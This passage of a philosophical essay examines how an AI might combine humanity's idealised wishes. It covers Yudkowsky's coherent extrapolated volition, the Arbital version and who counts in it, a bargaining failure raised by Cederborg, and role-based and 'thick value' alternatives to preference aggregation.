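Yudkowsky's AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed and few strongly opposed them, giving more weight to strong and settled wishes. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. If strengths added up, each person in the minority would have to care six times as much as each person in the majority just to match them. Comparing the strength of different people's wishes requires a common unit, and Yudkowsky does not say how to find one.

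Yudkowsky identified three reasons for caution about an extrapolated wish. It may be spread out, so that it could go several ways. It may be muddled, like the wish of someone who would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he did not. Bykvist's man, who would regret either marrying or staying single, is a similar case. And it may be distant, or hard to explain to the person as he is now. Suppose our distant idealised selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. The AI should therefore need much more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something.

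He expected some agreement because hatreds tend to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast may hate each other, so their wishes conflict, while the wishes of people who love everyone reinforce one another. This is plausible for two groups of similar size, but not for the prejudiced majority who want to drive out a single family, because they all hate the same people.

If no agreement emerged, the AI was not to invent any. Yudkowsky would let it vary how far it extrapolated and try one other order of steps, but it should then stop, since there may be nothing that humanity wants in this sense. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the reference website Arbital, sets out his later version and is more confident. If people agree that they do not want a machine to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and leave the toppings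 alone. If they seem to agree about nothing, the programmers have probably chosen a silly method of extrapolation.

Changing the method for working out people's idealised preferences is reasonable when it fails to predict that they want to live. But someone who keeps changing the method until people agree may be choosing the answer. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the method that passed would probably be the one whose remaining flaws nobody had noticed.

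The proposals so far differ as follows:

| Proposal | Whom it idealises | How it settles conflicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau | Citizens considering the common interest | Majority vote, as evidence | A shared will, if there is a common interest |
| Firth | One impartial observer | The observer's reaction | A judge's verdict |
| Railton | Everyone affected | Equal weight for each interest | An aggregate |
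| Rawls | People ignorant of their own position | Removal of what would divide them | A consensus that one person could reach alone |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity, extrapolated together | Action only where wishes cohere | A partial consensus, weighted by strength |

### Whose wishes enter

A method that combines everyone's extrapolated wishes must specify who counts as "everyone". Yudkowsky started with all living people. He considered giving each person a separate extrapolation and share of the future, but thought the programmers would then have to fix the rules between individuals permanently. Starting with a combined extrapolation lets people choose separate shares later, but he thought the reverse change would be impossible. He also worried about infants, whose minds may not yet contain any wish to become adults.

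Arbital explains why the list omits animals and the dead. If the living would, on reflection, want animals' extrapolated wishes to count, the AI will discover this, but a mistaken decision by the programmers to include animals from the start may be permanent. Animals might also turn out to have alarming preferences when extrapolated. They could still be protected if left out, because most people would have little to gain from hurting animals in a rich future, so a minority who cared a great deal could prevent it.

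This protection depends on what Dworkin called external preferences, since the minority want something for the animals and not for themselves. If we excluded external preferences to stop prejudice from counting, we would also exclude the only wishes on the animals' behalf.

The argument for leaving out animals would also justify leaving out everyone but the programmers. They could start with only their own extrapolated wishes, reasoning that if it is right to consult everyone else, those wishes will include doing so. Arbital recognises this and appeals instead to fairness and to avoiding a struggle for control. All living people are a simple group that others might accept without much argument, and it would be mean to leave out small children or remote tribes just because they have no power.

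A reader disputes this in a comment beneath the article, listing people who would prefer other starting points, such as someone who wants to count everyone who has ever lived, someone who wants to include future generations, and a rich person who wants to weight people by their present influence. Equal weight for the living would greatly reduce the influence of many investors and officials, so it might not prevent a struggle. The commenter seems right that no starting point is neutral. Equal weight still has the advantage of being fair, but that is a moral argument for it and does not follow from anyone's preferences.

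### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky's remark in the essay that his proposal was "already obsolete" concerned a specific problem, though people sometimes take it to mean that he declared the whole proposal obsolete almost at once. He had confused a method for asking what kind of future people want with a description of a pleasant future. Rules that require a great deal of agreement before anything changes might be good to live under, but as part of that method they could make it too hard to replace a bad method with a better one.

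According to Arbital, extrapolated volition is the ideal aim for an extremely capable AI only if its makers are very confident that they can give it complicated goals, and a first attempt should have a more limited task. People might agree to use extrapolated volition later, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it. An actual agreement would avoid Dworkin's objection, since people would have consented to the procedure. However, the method of extrapolation may change what people turn out to want, whereas a good measurement does not change the electron's mass.

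Both versions discuss the possibility that most people's extrapolated wishes are selfish. For example, 90 per cent of humanity might be happy to let people create and torture artificial beings. In 2004, Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen. He suggested that someone might approve or reject the predicted outcome but not change it, since allowing the programmers to edit it would amount to letting them take over the world.

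Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI would also extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project, and use it to accept or reject the extrapolated volition of humanity. If the result was rejected, the AI would extrapolate humanity's volition again, leaving out any part of a person's idealised self that would ignore other people if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volition led it to reject this second result too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives a few people a veto and uses a moral standard to decide which wishes count.

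In a signed note of 2023, Yudkowsky discussed a danger that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out in one way of settling conflicts. Representatives of different people's wishes bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 99 per cent of people want a wonderful future, worth 1 to each of them, and 1 per cent want to torment everyone else, which is worth −100 to each victim. If bargaining fails, each member of the majority can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is worse than nothing, so the majority would give up the whole future to avoid it. As with the Nash product, the result depends on what happens without a deal. Yudkowsky agreed that a random dictator was an unacceptable fallback. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not clever enough to carry out the proposal, and that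 it was probably a bad idea for ordinary humans to try.

These checks make more sense if the collective result does not define what is right. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that it would have "no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. Arbital connects what a person means by "right" with that person's own extrapolated volition, not with humanity's. The collective version is meant to be a fair way for people to share control of a powerful machine. So it can succeed as a compromise even if Smith is wrong about convergence, but that would not show that the compromise was good.

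### Norms and values instead of preferences

Some researchers would give up the attempt to combine humanity's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards. There would be many systems with different standards, rather than one that pursued humanity's combined preferences.

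They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking does not record. Preferences also change, and some values may not be comparable on one scale. We cannot simply infer preferences from behaviour either. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out that someone is trying to frustrate his own preferences, even if we favour simpler explanations. For example, a man who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be trying to lose and succeeding.

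A preference theorist can accept much of this. A lawyer serves her clients better by following the rules of her profession than by guessing what would most satisfy everyone, and the same may be true of a machine. Good role-based standards could therefore be a way to satisfy people's preferences, just as the councillor's deference to residents was compatible with any theory of what made their lives go well.

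A negotiated agreement may also not count for much if people accept a standard because they misunderstand it or have learned to ask for little. If we ask instead what they would accept with good information and equal power, we are relying on a hypothetical agreement again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that an actual negotiation among imperfect people is still better than a calculation on their behalf, because it gives them a say. Dworkin's painting example supports that reply, but the reply concerns who is entitled to decide, not what is good for the people involved.

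*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing bare preference rankings with "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why. It describes how a person's desire for meaningful connection can be replaced by a measure of her time on a website, then by a count of daily users, and finally by a company's revenue. A ranking based on her choices would not distinguish friendship from compulsive scrolling. Rankings would also treat a dispute about free speech as a difference in taste, even though each side has reasons that the other could examine.

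They consider idealised and laundered preferences as a remedy, but object that these depend on standards from outside the theory, because preferences alone do not determine what counts as full information or which influences distort a choice. This objection seems right about several of the conditions in earlier sections, such as a calm state of mind, but is less convincing about information. Sobel explained why someone should know what her options are like, and his explanation did not first assume which of them is good for her.

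The criticism also applies mainly to a narrow kind of theory. Edelman and colleagues criticise an approach in which preferences need only satisfy mathematical conditions, such as transitivity, and carry no information about their origin or justification. By contrast, Brandt's therapy examines where a desire came from, and Smith's rational person looks for general desires that justify particular ones. Even a simple preference theory can record that someone values honesty only because it produces trust, by treating honesty as a means. The thought that family is part of a good life is harder for such a theory to represent, because family is not a means to that life.

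Thick models do not clearly avoid idealisation either. Edelman and colleagues want them to distinguish real values from fads and addictions by what most people would recognise as a value, and genuine changes of values from manipulation by what someone would endorse after reflection and further deliberation. Both tests rely on hypothetical attitudes. If people would endorse different changes depending on how they deliberated, a richer description of their values would help them explain the disagreement but might not settle it. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

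A thick model would clearly help when information is missing. If the AI knew that Ann wanted the city for its concerts and Ben wanted the coast for his health, it might find them a seaside town with an orchestra. Without such a town, the AI would understand their reasons better but would still have to choose between the city and the coast.
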